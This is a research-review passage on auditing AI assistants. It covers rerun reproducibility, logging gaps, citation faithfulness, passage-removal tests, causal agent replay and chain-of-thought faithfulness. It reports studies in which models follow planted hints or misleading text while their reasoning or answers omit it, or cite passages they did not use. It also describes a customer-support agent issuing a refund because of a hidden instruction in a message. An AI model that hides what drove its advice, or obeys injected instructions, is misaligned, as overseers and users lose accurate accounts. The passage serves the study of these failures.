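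The decision can also change when the tool sequence stays the same. This happened in three cases on the transaction alerts, where GPT-OSS, an open model, repeated its tool sequence on 92% of cases and its decision on 86%. Comparing tool sequences therefore can't replace comparing decisions, or vice versa.

The number of runs also affects the score. Suppose a system gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently on each run. The chance that $k$ runs all agree is $0.9^k + 0.1^k$, which is 73% for three runs but about 43% for eight. In the IBM study, the hosted models had three runs per case and the local models had eight, so the comparison favors the hosted models.

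For the same reason, a handful of matching runs is weak evidence of consistency. If a system departs from its usual answer in a fraction $p$ of runs, the probability that five runs show no departure is $(1-p)^5$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 0.45. Suzuki points out that five identical runs therefore rule out only a rate above 45%. By the same formula, ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 identical runs.

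The logs in the IBM study were inadequate for some of these comparisons. They did not consistently keep the arguments and results of tool calls. When the decision changed between runs, the logging program rewrote the logs with empty lists of tool outputs, so the evidence was missing where it was most needed. If the program could not find a valid decision in the agent's text, it entered a default label without marking it as a default. The logs also listed the Claude models' temperature as zero, but the program had never sent that setting to the provider, so a replay based on the logs would have used the wrong temperature. The 84% and 26% therefore describe Claude Sonnet 4 at Anthropic's default temperature.

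In July 2026, Khatchadourian repeated the comparison with newer models and better logs (*DFAH-Bench*, 2026). The paper reports the average share of three runs that gave the most common result, which cannot fall below one third. For decisions, the average was about 95% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. For the full path, including arguments and results, it was 52% and 45%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same tools in the same order all three times, but in the first run it worded one search slightly differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases. A RAG assistant that lets the model write its own search queries could vary in the same way.

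A fixed workflow seems to remove most of this variation. In a separate test, two small models on local hardware always had to make the same four lookups. In every case with complete records, their decisions, final texts and tool results were identical across eight runs. A basic RAG assistant that passes each question directly to search is closer to this fixed workflow than to an agent that chooses its own lookups.

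Agreement also does not show whether the records are complete. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of 48 runs, the remaining records still agreed perfectly. Comparing them with a second record exposed every deletion, as in Zhao's experiment with agent logs.

### Evidence from medicine and aviation

No published study appears to have rerun logged cases from a working clinical or aviation assistant. The closest studies repeat test questions or simulated tasks.

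In medicine, *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) found that three models differed markedly in how well they repeated their own prescriptions at temperature zero. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the actions of agents that could order tests or medicines in a simulated patient record system. Two small open models attempted 50 tasks five times each, at two temperatures.

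With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed orders in some runs but not in others. In 28, the runs differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to test for. In 22 of the 43 tasks, every run failed the benchmark, so the scores did not show these differences. These rates do not apply to hospital assistants, because the models were small and the researchers deliberately turned randomness on. At a temperature of 0.05, the clinical content never differed between runs, and at zero the runs repeated exactly.

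The closest aviation study, *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 models on 73 emergency-procedure tasks in a simulated cockpit, running each task three times. The best model completed the task safely in 72.6% of its runs, but succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks. Models sometimes left out steps they had carried out in another run of the same task. They had no manual to consult, so the results reflect the models' own knowledge and are weak evidence of how an assistant that searches approved documents would perform. The design is useful for replay because the simulated cockpit is deterministic. The same actions always produce the same final state, so any difference between runs comes from the model.

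### Live reruns and frozen ones

Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways to rerun a case. In a live rerun, the system calls its tools again and may get new data. In a frozen rerun, the investigator supplies the recorded data or a preserved copy of the environment.

Suppose that, in the torque case, the repair station removes revision C from the index the day after the incident. A live rerun then finds revision D and recommends 38 N·m. This shows that the correction works for that question, but it doesn't reproduce the fault. To reproduce the fault, the investigator has to run the search on build 118, or skip the search and give the model the stored prompt. Using the stored prompt tests only the writing stage. Changing a passage in that prompt would be a separate experiment to test whether the passage influenced the answer.

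Freezing the data can be awkward if the assistant writes its own search queries, because a rerun may produce a slightly different query for which the record has no reply. Khatchadourian notes that the experimenter then needs a rule for unmatched requests. A preserved index avoids the problem because the assistant can search it with any query.

Some software also keeps the model's replies fixed during a replay. In the design of *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the log stores every reply, and when the program makes the same request during replay, it receives the stored reply instead of a new one. Because the model never runs, a successful strict replay shows only that the surrounding program is reproducible, although the paper treats it as proof that the run is. The replay can help find a fault in the code that assembles prompts or displays answers, but it cannot show that the model would give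 the same advice again.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, offers five replay modes and states what each one guarantees. Three of them inspect the record without running anything. Its documentation describes rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as "a new experiment" and does not claim exact replay of such calls.

### Finding the pieces

To run a frozen replay, an investigator has to find the right index, template, settings and documents. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested how much the organisation of the records matters. Their system, QuantHarness, uses language models to write trading strategies and test them on past market data. This is another finance example, and the system produces software rather than advice.

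In one experiment, a language model acting as auditor received three versions of each of 44 run records. The first had descriptive file names, links between related files and an index by type of evidence. The second had the same contents, but its files were numbered and it had no links or index. The third had only the final files. The auditor had to find the evidence within 12 tool calls, and a program then tried to replay the run from what the auditor had found. All 44 replays succeeded with the first version, and none succeeded with the other two.

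This result is less dramatic than it looks, because a replay could go ahead only if the auditor had found every necessary file, so missing one counted the same as missing all of them. With the unorganised records, the auditor still found 43% of the evidence. The organised version also came with a tool that fetched several items in one call, which made the limit of 12 much easier to meet. A patient human investigator might have managed with the numbered files. The replay reran only the checks on the finished strategy and the test on past data, which are both ordinary software. It reused the saved verdict of the language model that had reviewed the strategy.

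The practical lesson probably still holds. A repair station may have stored build 118, template version 7 and the sampling settings, but an investigator could fail to assemble them if they are in three systems under unrelated names. Links like those in AuditWeave would help.

### When the model no longer exists

A recorded case cannot be rerun once the provider has withdrawn the model, however well organised the records are. According to Suzuki, providers retire hosted model versions on months' notice. Manufacturers in the EU must keep a medical device's technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for an implant. The model will therefore be unavailable for most of the period in which someone might question the record.

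Model retirement has already prevented a check in one clinical study. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* used a temperature of 0.1 for its main experiment and later tested whether zero would have given the same diagnoses. For eight model configurations, the study reran a sample of the cases at both settings, and the two sets of diagnoses agreed 97.5% of the time. It could not test the two Claude configurations because Anthropic had retired those exact versions.

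A model can also change while it is still available. In Suzuki's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, but the label for one or two prompts differed between the days, even though the model's identifier had not changed. A repair station that logged only the identifier would have no way to tell that the model had changed.

An organisation that runs an open model itself can archive the weights, software and drivers with its records. Customers of hosted models can keep little more than the recorded inputs and outputs. The fuller archive is an advantage for regulated work, but only as long as the hardware lasts, because a new type of GPU can change the results. Suzuki therefore recommends rerunning the stored cases on the new equipment and listing every assessment that differs.

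That may be enough for many purposes. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), writing about software development in regulated industries in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that an organisation can trace a decision without being able to repeat the model's execution. In their scheme, the model may reach its result by any route, but the result takes effect only after passing checks fixed in advance. The organisation records the starting state, the settings, the steps taken, the results of the checks and what it finally accepted.

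The paper illustrates this with an AI that adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment program. In one run the AI writes the check directly, and in another it structures the code differently. Both versions pass all the tests, so either is acceptable. A third version uses an unapproved software library, and the process rejects it. An auditor can see from the record why the organisation accepted a version, without running the AI again. The argument is conceptual and depends on having the right checks. The paper notes that if nobody specified whether the program should accept account numbers in lower case, two versions could both pass and still behave differently.

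The obvious way to check the torque assistant's answer is to compare it with the current manual, which takes a minute and does not depend on how the model reached the answer. A record that the technician opened the right page of revision D would be better evidence of safe practice than a perfect replay of the assistant. A treatment recommendation is harder to check, because judging the advice may take as much judgement as producing it.

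Suzuki replies to this kind of argument that stored outputs cannot show whether the approved system still behaves as it did, or which past answers a change would affect. Both positions seem right, for different tasks. A good record is usually enough to explain who relied on what in a past case. Exact replay is much more useful when an operator needs to replace a model or a manual safely, because every difference between the old and new runs then comes from the change.

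### Reading the result

What a rerun shows depends on its conditions. In the torque case, the possibilities look like this:

| Conditions of the rerun | It gives 45 N·m again | It gives 38 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| Current index, without revision C | The wrong value has another source, such as the model's training | The correction works for this question |
| Build 118 and a hosted model | The system can still give the recorded answer | Very little, until the investigator repeats the run many times |
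| Build 118, a tested deterministic server and the same type of GPU | The recorded configuration does produce the recorded answer | The record is wrong or incomplete, or the setup differs from it |
| Stored model reply | The surrounding program handles the reply as before | The surrounding program has changed |

The hosted case is the most common and the easiest to misread. A single mismatch might be ordinary variation, so it does not show that anyone falsified the log. The investigator could run the case 100 times. If 45 N·m never appeared, that would be grounds for suspicion, because an answer with a 3% chance per run would appear at least once in about 95% of such tests. An unannounced change by the provider could still explain the result.

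Even an exact match does not show that the advice was right. With only revision C in the prompt, the assistant could recommend 45 N·m on every run, and the bolt would be too tight each time. Determinism can also hide uncertainty. If a model gives two torque values almost equal probability, an ordinary server will sometimes return one and sometimes the other, so a few repeat runs may reveal this uncertainty. A deterministic server returns the same value every time. Suzuki notes that researchers use disagreement between runs as a sign of uncertainty, and that the operator of a deterministic system can still look for such disagreement by deliberately varying the configuration.

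## Whether a cited passage influenced the answer

A perfect replay of the torque case would return "Tighten to 45 N·m (C-014)" every time, but it would not show whether passage C-014 influenced the figure. Anyone can confirm that the passage supports the answer by reading it. Whether the passage influenced the answer depends on what the model would have written without it, and no log entry contains that.

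A cited passage can support an answer without influencing it, as when the model produces 45 N·m from its training and cites C-014 because the number matches. A passage can also influence an answer it does not support. If C-015 gives only the bolt's size, for example, the model might use that size to produce a typical torque of 45 N·m and then cite C-015. A technician who opened C-015 would see that it gives no torque, but reading C-014 would not show that the model had produced the figure without using it.

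Whether a cited passage influenced the answer matters most when a manual changes. Replacing revision C with revision D corrects the assistant's advice if the assistant takes its figures from the retrieved passages. If the figures come from training instead, the assistant may keep recommending the old 45 N·m even with revision D in the prompt, and the repair station needs a different remedy.

### How often sources support medical answers

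It is easier to measure whether a cited source supports an answer than whether it influenced the answer. In SourceCheckup, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Wu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the web sources cited in medical answers supported those answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Verifiable by Construction*, reporting that at least half of the responses lacked full support. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a valid link did not guarantee full support, even when the model had searched for sources before answering.

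Scoring whole responses is strict, because one unsupported statement fails the entire answer. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a five-statement answer passes only 59% of the time. Most of the newer studies score individual statements or citations, so their figures do not show whether models have improved since SourceCheckup.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines on cardiovascular disease and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections and had to attach an exact quotation to each clinical claim. A program checked whether the quotation was in the source, and a language model judged whether the quotation alone established the claim. GPT-5-mini did best, with quotations that fully supported 78.3% of its claims, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.6%. Claude Opus 5 reached 37.1%, although 98.0% of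 its claims came with a quotation that was in the source.

Most of that shortfall came from quoting too little. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the sections each model had read, they found full support for 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 92.8% of GPT-5-mini's. A clinician using such a tool would often have to open the guideline to finish the check, but would usually find the evidence there.

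Results are worse on the open web. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI-written overviews above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that appeared on none of its cited pages. The overviews' accuracy, graded against criteria written by physicians, was unrelated to how well the sources supported them, so support from sources is not a reliable sign that the advice is right.

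*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, found that 37.4% of citations to real papers fully supported the claim and another 46.7% partly supported it. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed evidence further into the papers. Current models mostly cite real documents, but those documents often support only part of the claim. The best results come from the setting closest to a hospital assistant, where the model is given a few approved guidelines and told to quote them.

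### Planting words in the wrong passage

A claim may come from the model's training even when the cited passage supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected the statement. This is stricter than the faithfulness score that Kim and colleagues describe, which tests only for support. Wallat and colleagues suspected that models often post-rationalise, which means they answer from memory and then cite a passage with matching words.

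The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for RAG. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short statement for which the model had cited a passage, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a passage that the model had not cited for that statement. Then they ran the question again. The added words give little reason to cite an otherwise unsuitable passage, so the researchers treated a citation to it as a sign of post-rationalisation.

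When the words were planted in a randomly chosen document, the model cited it in 116 of 936 tests (12%). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The 57% is the share of tests in which one model cited a passage that researchers had doctored. But the paper's abstract presents it as a share of citations, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a finding about current RAG systems in general. The share of ordinary citations that a model adds after the fact could be much lower or higher.

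Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

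With relevant but uncited passages, this happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control was essential for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of tests, but it had cited all of them without planting, so this rate is not evidence that planting caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the target statement, the rate was 11% to 20%.

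They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was about three percentage points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

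These experiments show that a citation can follow the wording of a passage rather than its meaning, but not that the answer came from training. In the Batman example, the model could have read the name in the article about Ledger and attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the doctored passage does contain the words, so a model instructed to cite its passages may just be following those instructions.

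Some evidence suggests that language models produce answers and citations through partly separate processes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identified components in a language model that produce citations. Strengthening them by a fifth restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening a related set of components removed 9 of 13 spurious citations and slightly reduced correctness. If other models work in the same way, a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

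### Removing a passage

A more direct test is to delete a passage from the stored prompt, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines the influence of a document $d$ on a claim $c$ as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{influence}(d, c) = P(c \mid d \text{ present}) - P(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

Suppose the torque assistant recommends 45 N·m with probability 0.90 when passage C-014 is in the prompt. If the probability falls to 0.20 without the passage, the influence is 0.70, and the answer depended heavily on the passage. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the influence is 0.02, and the assistant would have given the same advice almost as often without the passage.

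An operator who runs an open model can calculate these probabilities from the token scores. If a hosted model does not provide those scores, the operator has to repeat each prompt and count the answers. Ten runs of each prompt would usually be enough to tell 0.90 from 0.20. Telling 0.90 from 0.88 takes many more, because the expected difference does not reach even twice its standard error until about 2,000 runs of each prompt.

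A small influence has more than one possible explanation. The model may know the figure from training, or another passage in the prompt may contain it. Suppose C-031 is a summary table that repeats the torque given in C-014. These invented probabilities show the problem:

| Passages left in the prompt | Probability of 45 N·m if the model relies on the passages | Probability of 45 N·m if the model knows the figure from training |
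|---|---|---|
| C-014 and C-031 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C-031 only | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| C-014 only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.87 |

Removing either passage alone gives the same results in both columns, and each passage looks unimportant. Only removing both passages shows that the model in the middle column depended on them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found this effect in real documents. They chose questions about long reports and filings in which the necessary fact appeared more than once, then covered the fact with grey boxes. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the location listed in the benchmark, but only 53% did when they covered every copy they had found. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the listed location was covered but not when all the known copies were.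 The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four.

Copies of necessary facts were also common. In a separate sample of 154 questions, about a fifth had such a copy outside the listed location, and a human review suggested that the true share was nearer a third. Among questions about financial reports, the share was just over half. The study did not include maintenance manuals, but a manual that gives a torque in both a procedure and a table would cause the same difficulty. Search makes the problem worse because passages that repeat a fact tend to match the same question.

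One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages the effect of adding a passage over every order in which the passages could arrive. In the middle column, adding C-014 first raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.89, and adding it second raises it from 0.88 to 0.90:

$$\frac{(0.89 - 0.20) + (0.90 - 0.88)}{2} = 0.355$$

The same calculation gives 0.345 for C-031, and the two shares add up to the full effect of 0.70. The method soon requires a lot of computation, since an exact calculation for ten passages needs all 1,024 combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also points out that the method assumes the documents are independent, although documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap. Equal shares do not mean that the model used both passages. Yuan and colleagues note that if two regions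 state the same fact, covering either or both cannot show which one the model used.

### Altering a passage

An investigator could also change the torque from 45 to 51 N·m in every passage that contains it, instead of deleting it. If the assistant then recommends 51 N·m, it is almost certainly taking the number from the prompt, because it is very unlikely to have learned that figure for this bolt. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) applies this idea to medicine with a dataset that replaces the treatment named in a clinical question and in the trial evidence with an invented word, a different medical treatment, something non-medical or a toxic substance. The model must then say what the evidence shows.

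The replacement has to be plausible. A model that rejects 4,500 N·m as absurd may still have relied on the original passage, which gave 45 N·m. Similarly, a model that rejects evidence in favour of a poison would seem to ignore its sources, but it may only be applying a sensible check.

Influence scores also depend on how changes in the answer are measured. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and removed each of the ten supplied passages in turn. They report that one of the cited sources had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones shifted the output. Their system had no access to token probabilities, so it measured how much the wording of the answer and the list of citations changed. A rephrased sentence would therefore count as influence even if the answer was still "yes".

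The system also normally uses the median score for that question as the threshold for "influential", so it labels about half of the passages influential even if all the changes are trivial. It calls a cited passage with a low score a "hallucinated citation". In the torque example with two copies, C-014 could receive that label even though it states the correct source of the figure and the model may well have read it.

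### Causal Agent Replay

When an assistant writes its own search queries or makes several lookups, an investigator also wants to know which step went wrong. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests this by deleting one document from the results of one search and rerunning the assistant from that point. Everything before the deletion comes from the log, so it is identical in both runs.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) extends the approach to any step of an agent's work. Its main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call caused the loss, but the agent had decided to make it one step earlier. Asking a language model to identify the responsible step from the record is unreliable. Shah cites a benchmark on which the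 best accuracy was about 14%.

Shah's software restores the exact state before a chosen step, including the instructions, tool definitions and all earlier messages. It then changes one thing and lets the agent continue. It can sample the agent's action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model. In the torque case, an investigator could replace the three passages from revision C with the correct one from revision D and see whether the advice became 38 N·m.

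Hosted models can vary from run to run even at temperature zero, so a changed outcome after one rerun might be due to chance. To account for this, the software runs each continuation many times and compares the share of bad outcomes, with confidence intervals. It also measures how often a plain replay reproduces the recorded actions. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly.

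Redrawing an early step also makes the agent redo all its later decisions. In the refund example, redrawing the order lookup could appear to prevent the refund simply because the agent got another chance to decide. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance, because the result is settled after that step.

This rule cannot handle a failure that needs two mistakes together, so the software also estimates Shapley values for the steps. Shah tested both methods on artificial processes with known causes. In a process with three steps, the rule correctly identified the decisive middle one. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The total effect was 0.91, which fits a 30% chance that each step fails when redrawn, since $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. On that assumption, the exact share of each step is

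$$\frac{(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)}{2} = 0.455$$

The software estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Testing the steps one at a time gave effects that added up to more than the true total.

This is good evidence that the calculations work when someone already knows the cause, but it does not show how often the software would find the right step in a real failure. Shah's demonstrations also used simulated tools. Real tools with side effects are outside the method's scope, because a replay could, for example, issue a refund a second time. Locating the step is fairly simple in a basic RAG assistant, which runs one search and gives one answer. The method would be more useful for an assistant that writes its own queries, where one badly worded query could determine everything that follows.

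### Reach and cost

If deleting C-014 and C-031 lowers the probability of 45 N·m from 0.90 to 0.20, the answer depended on those passages in that prompt. The test does not show how the model used them. It might have connected the figure to the pump's mounting bolt, or it might have copied the only number followed by "N·m". Both would give the same result here, but copying could be dangerous on a page with two torques. An investigator could check for copying by adding another torque to the passage, but would have to think of that possibility first. The model's written reasoning might suggest possibilities to test, but it is also output and may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

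Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining passages, and either change can alter the answer. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by covering random lines of the same total area, which changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of correct answers. Without such a control, a small difference after deletion is weak evidence that the cited passage influenced the answer.

The number of runs depends on how many combinations the operator tests. With ten passages, removing each in turn takes 11 runs per question, including the original, and removing every pair as well would add 45. Faizan and Alharthi turned off the single-passage test when they evaluated their system on 7,405 questions, where it would have required about 81,000 runs. Running the original prompt and the ten single-removal prompts ten times each on a hosted model takes 110 runs, so a repair station with 200 questions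 a day would need 22,000 runs a day to test them all.

It makes more sense to reserve removal tests for incidents and run alteration tests on a fixed set of questions before a new model or manual goes live. On a deterministic server, altering a figure everywhere it appears takes only two runs per question. It also tests whether the advice will change when the manual does, which is what the repair station most needs to know.

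## Whether the model's written reasoning explains its advice

Deleting or altering a passage can show that the torque answer depended on it, but not how the model got from the passage to the recommendation. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to supply that missing step. Suppose the torque assistant had written, "C-014 is the current revision and gives 45 N·m, so no warning is needed." To an investigator who found this in the log, it would seem to explain the recommendation by showing that the model had treated a withdrawn revision as the current one.

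Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so a false statement in its reasoning can cause a wrong answer. But the model does not have to rely on what it has written. It can also draw on the prompt and its training, which may have determined the figure of 45 N·m before the model wrote the sentence about revisions.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The faithfulness score that compares answers with passages uses the word in a different sense. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two common ways for reasoning to be unfaithful. The model may produce a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached, or it may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, although the words do not describe that computation. In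 the second case, deleting the reasoning would make the answer worse even though the text does not explain the answer.

### Planting a hint

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic devised the best-known test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail does not make an account more trustworthy.

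Both models date from early 2025. Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. It depended more on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

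These figures do not show that models have improved since 2025, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the criterion for counting a hint as acknowledged was broader, and that the hosted model may have changed.

The rates also depend on how the reasoning is scored. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted any matching keyword before turning to other judges, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. The two methods might give different scores to reasoning that mentions the professor and a plan to check independently but still ends at the professor's answer. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary variation between runs, in which case there was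 no influence to mention. The rates are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a hospital's assistant would fail to mention something that influenced its advice.

By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, a difference too large for these problems to explain. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. An operator who logs only the answer would lose most of this evidence.

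Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when no artificial hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard test questions, such as a model changing its argument to support the same answer to two contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

### Misleading text in clinical questions

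Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran the clinical experiment closest to the use of a retrieval assistant, in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions, much as a search might bring in one bad passage. The sentence either made an invented clinical claim in favour of a wrong option or only asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. Two open models, R1-14B and GPT-OSS-120B, were easier to mislead, choosing the wrong option 43% to 73% of the time.

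On a subset of 1,153 questions, the researchers checked whether the models mentioned the planted sentence. The two open models mentioned it in their reasoning in 81% to 98% of cases. Final answers mentioned it in 7% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The bare assertion misled the models most, and their answers mentioned it least. GPT-5.4, whose full reasoning is not available to customers, mentioned it in 13% of its answers. In the answers that did not mention the assertion, GPT-5.4 followed it 61% of the time.

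*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a wrong hint in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. These were short explanations that the researchers had asked for, so they are closer to what a clinician would see on the screen than to full reasoning.

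### Whether the answer needed the stated reasons

Other clinical studies remove a stated reason and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a phrase from the question. They then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in existing instruments and this experiment the closest partial solution. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 questions, in which 23.3% of the clinical concepts cited were necessary for the answer.

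Both results look worse than they are because the evidence was redundant. A patient with a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray probably has pneumonia, even if the notes leave out the cough. A doctor who honestly cited all three findings could therefore score zero on this test. Redundancy also hid the influence of a torque value that appeared in two passages.

In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, removing reasoning steps slightly lowered the overall accuracy of all three models. They write that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but they calculated the rate of improvement only over questions that a model had first got wrong, which for ChatGPT-5 was eight questions out of 100.

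Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts were necessary more often for wrong answers (39.8%) than for correct ones (21.2%), and less often when a model gave consistent answers. An uncertain model may change its answer after any edit, or without one, and the test would count that change as proof that the concept was necessary. The pattern may therefore largely reflect how stable the answers were.

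A third study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), changed clinical details and examined both the reasoning and the answers of 14 models, most of them small or old. One edit replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. For 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same.

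The reasoning is worrying because it described a different patient or condition from the one in the question. The unchanged answers are not a problem, because two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. Corrupting the reasoning left accuracy roughly unchanged, as did asking for an answer without any reasoning, so the written reasoning contributed little to the result for these models and questions.

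### When written reasoning is informative

The mountain sickness example also shows that written reasoning can expose an error even if it does not fully explain how the model made it. A clinician who read the reasoning would see "acute" where the question had "chronic" and know that something had gone wrong.

A model's written reasoning is most informative about how it reached its advice when it cannot do the task without writing. Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 50 mg of an antibiotic per kilogram per day, in three doses, from a liquid that contains 250 mg in 5 ml. The model might write 900 mg per day, then 300 mg per dose, then 6 ml. If it needs the first two numbers to reach the third, they are part of the calculation, and a pharmacist can check each one. Looking up a torque value takes a single step, so a model has little need to write anything down, and any reasoning it does write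 is weak evidence of how it got the value.

Bolla and colleagues found some support for this. DeepSeek-R1's cited concepts were necessary 58.2% of the time on hard questions, compared with about a third of the time overall. They call the result exploratory because only 23 questions counted as hard. Unstable answers could again explain part of the difference.

Linzmayer and Elhadad provide more direct evidence. They selected 40 pieces of reasoning in which R1-14B had followed the misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each one at regular intervals, attached the text before the cut to a version of the question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. With that sentence gone, any increase in the probability of the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning text. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about a third of the way through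 the reasoning when the misleading sentence was an invented clinical claim, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The study had no comparison with clean reasoning, so the later rise might partly reflect the point at which the model normally commits to an answer. But the reasoning text clearly carried some of the influence, even though it never mentioned the misleading sentence.

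The researchers also used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to spot answers that had been steered by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of GPT-OSS-120B's misled answers by reading that model's reasoning. When it read only final answers, its best result across all three models was 32%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers wrote GPT-4.1-mini's guidance using the same data they tested it on. Without the guidance, the rates were 46% and 18%.

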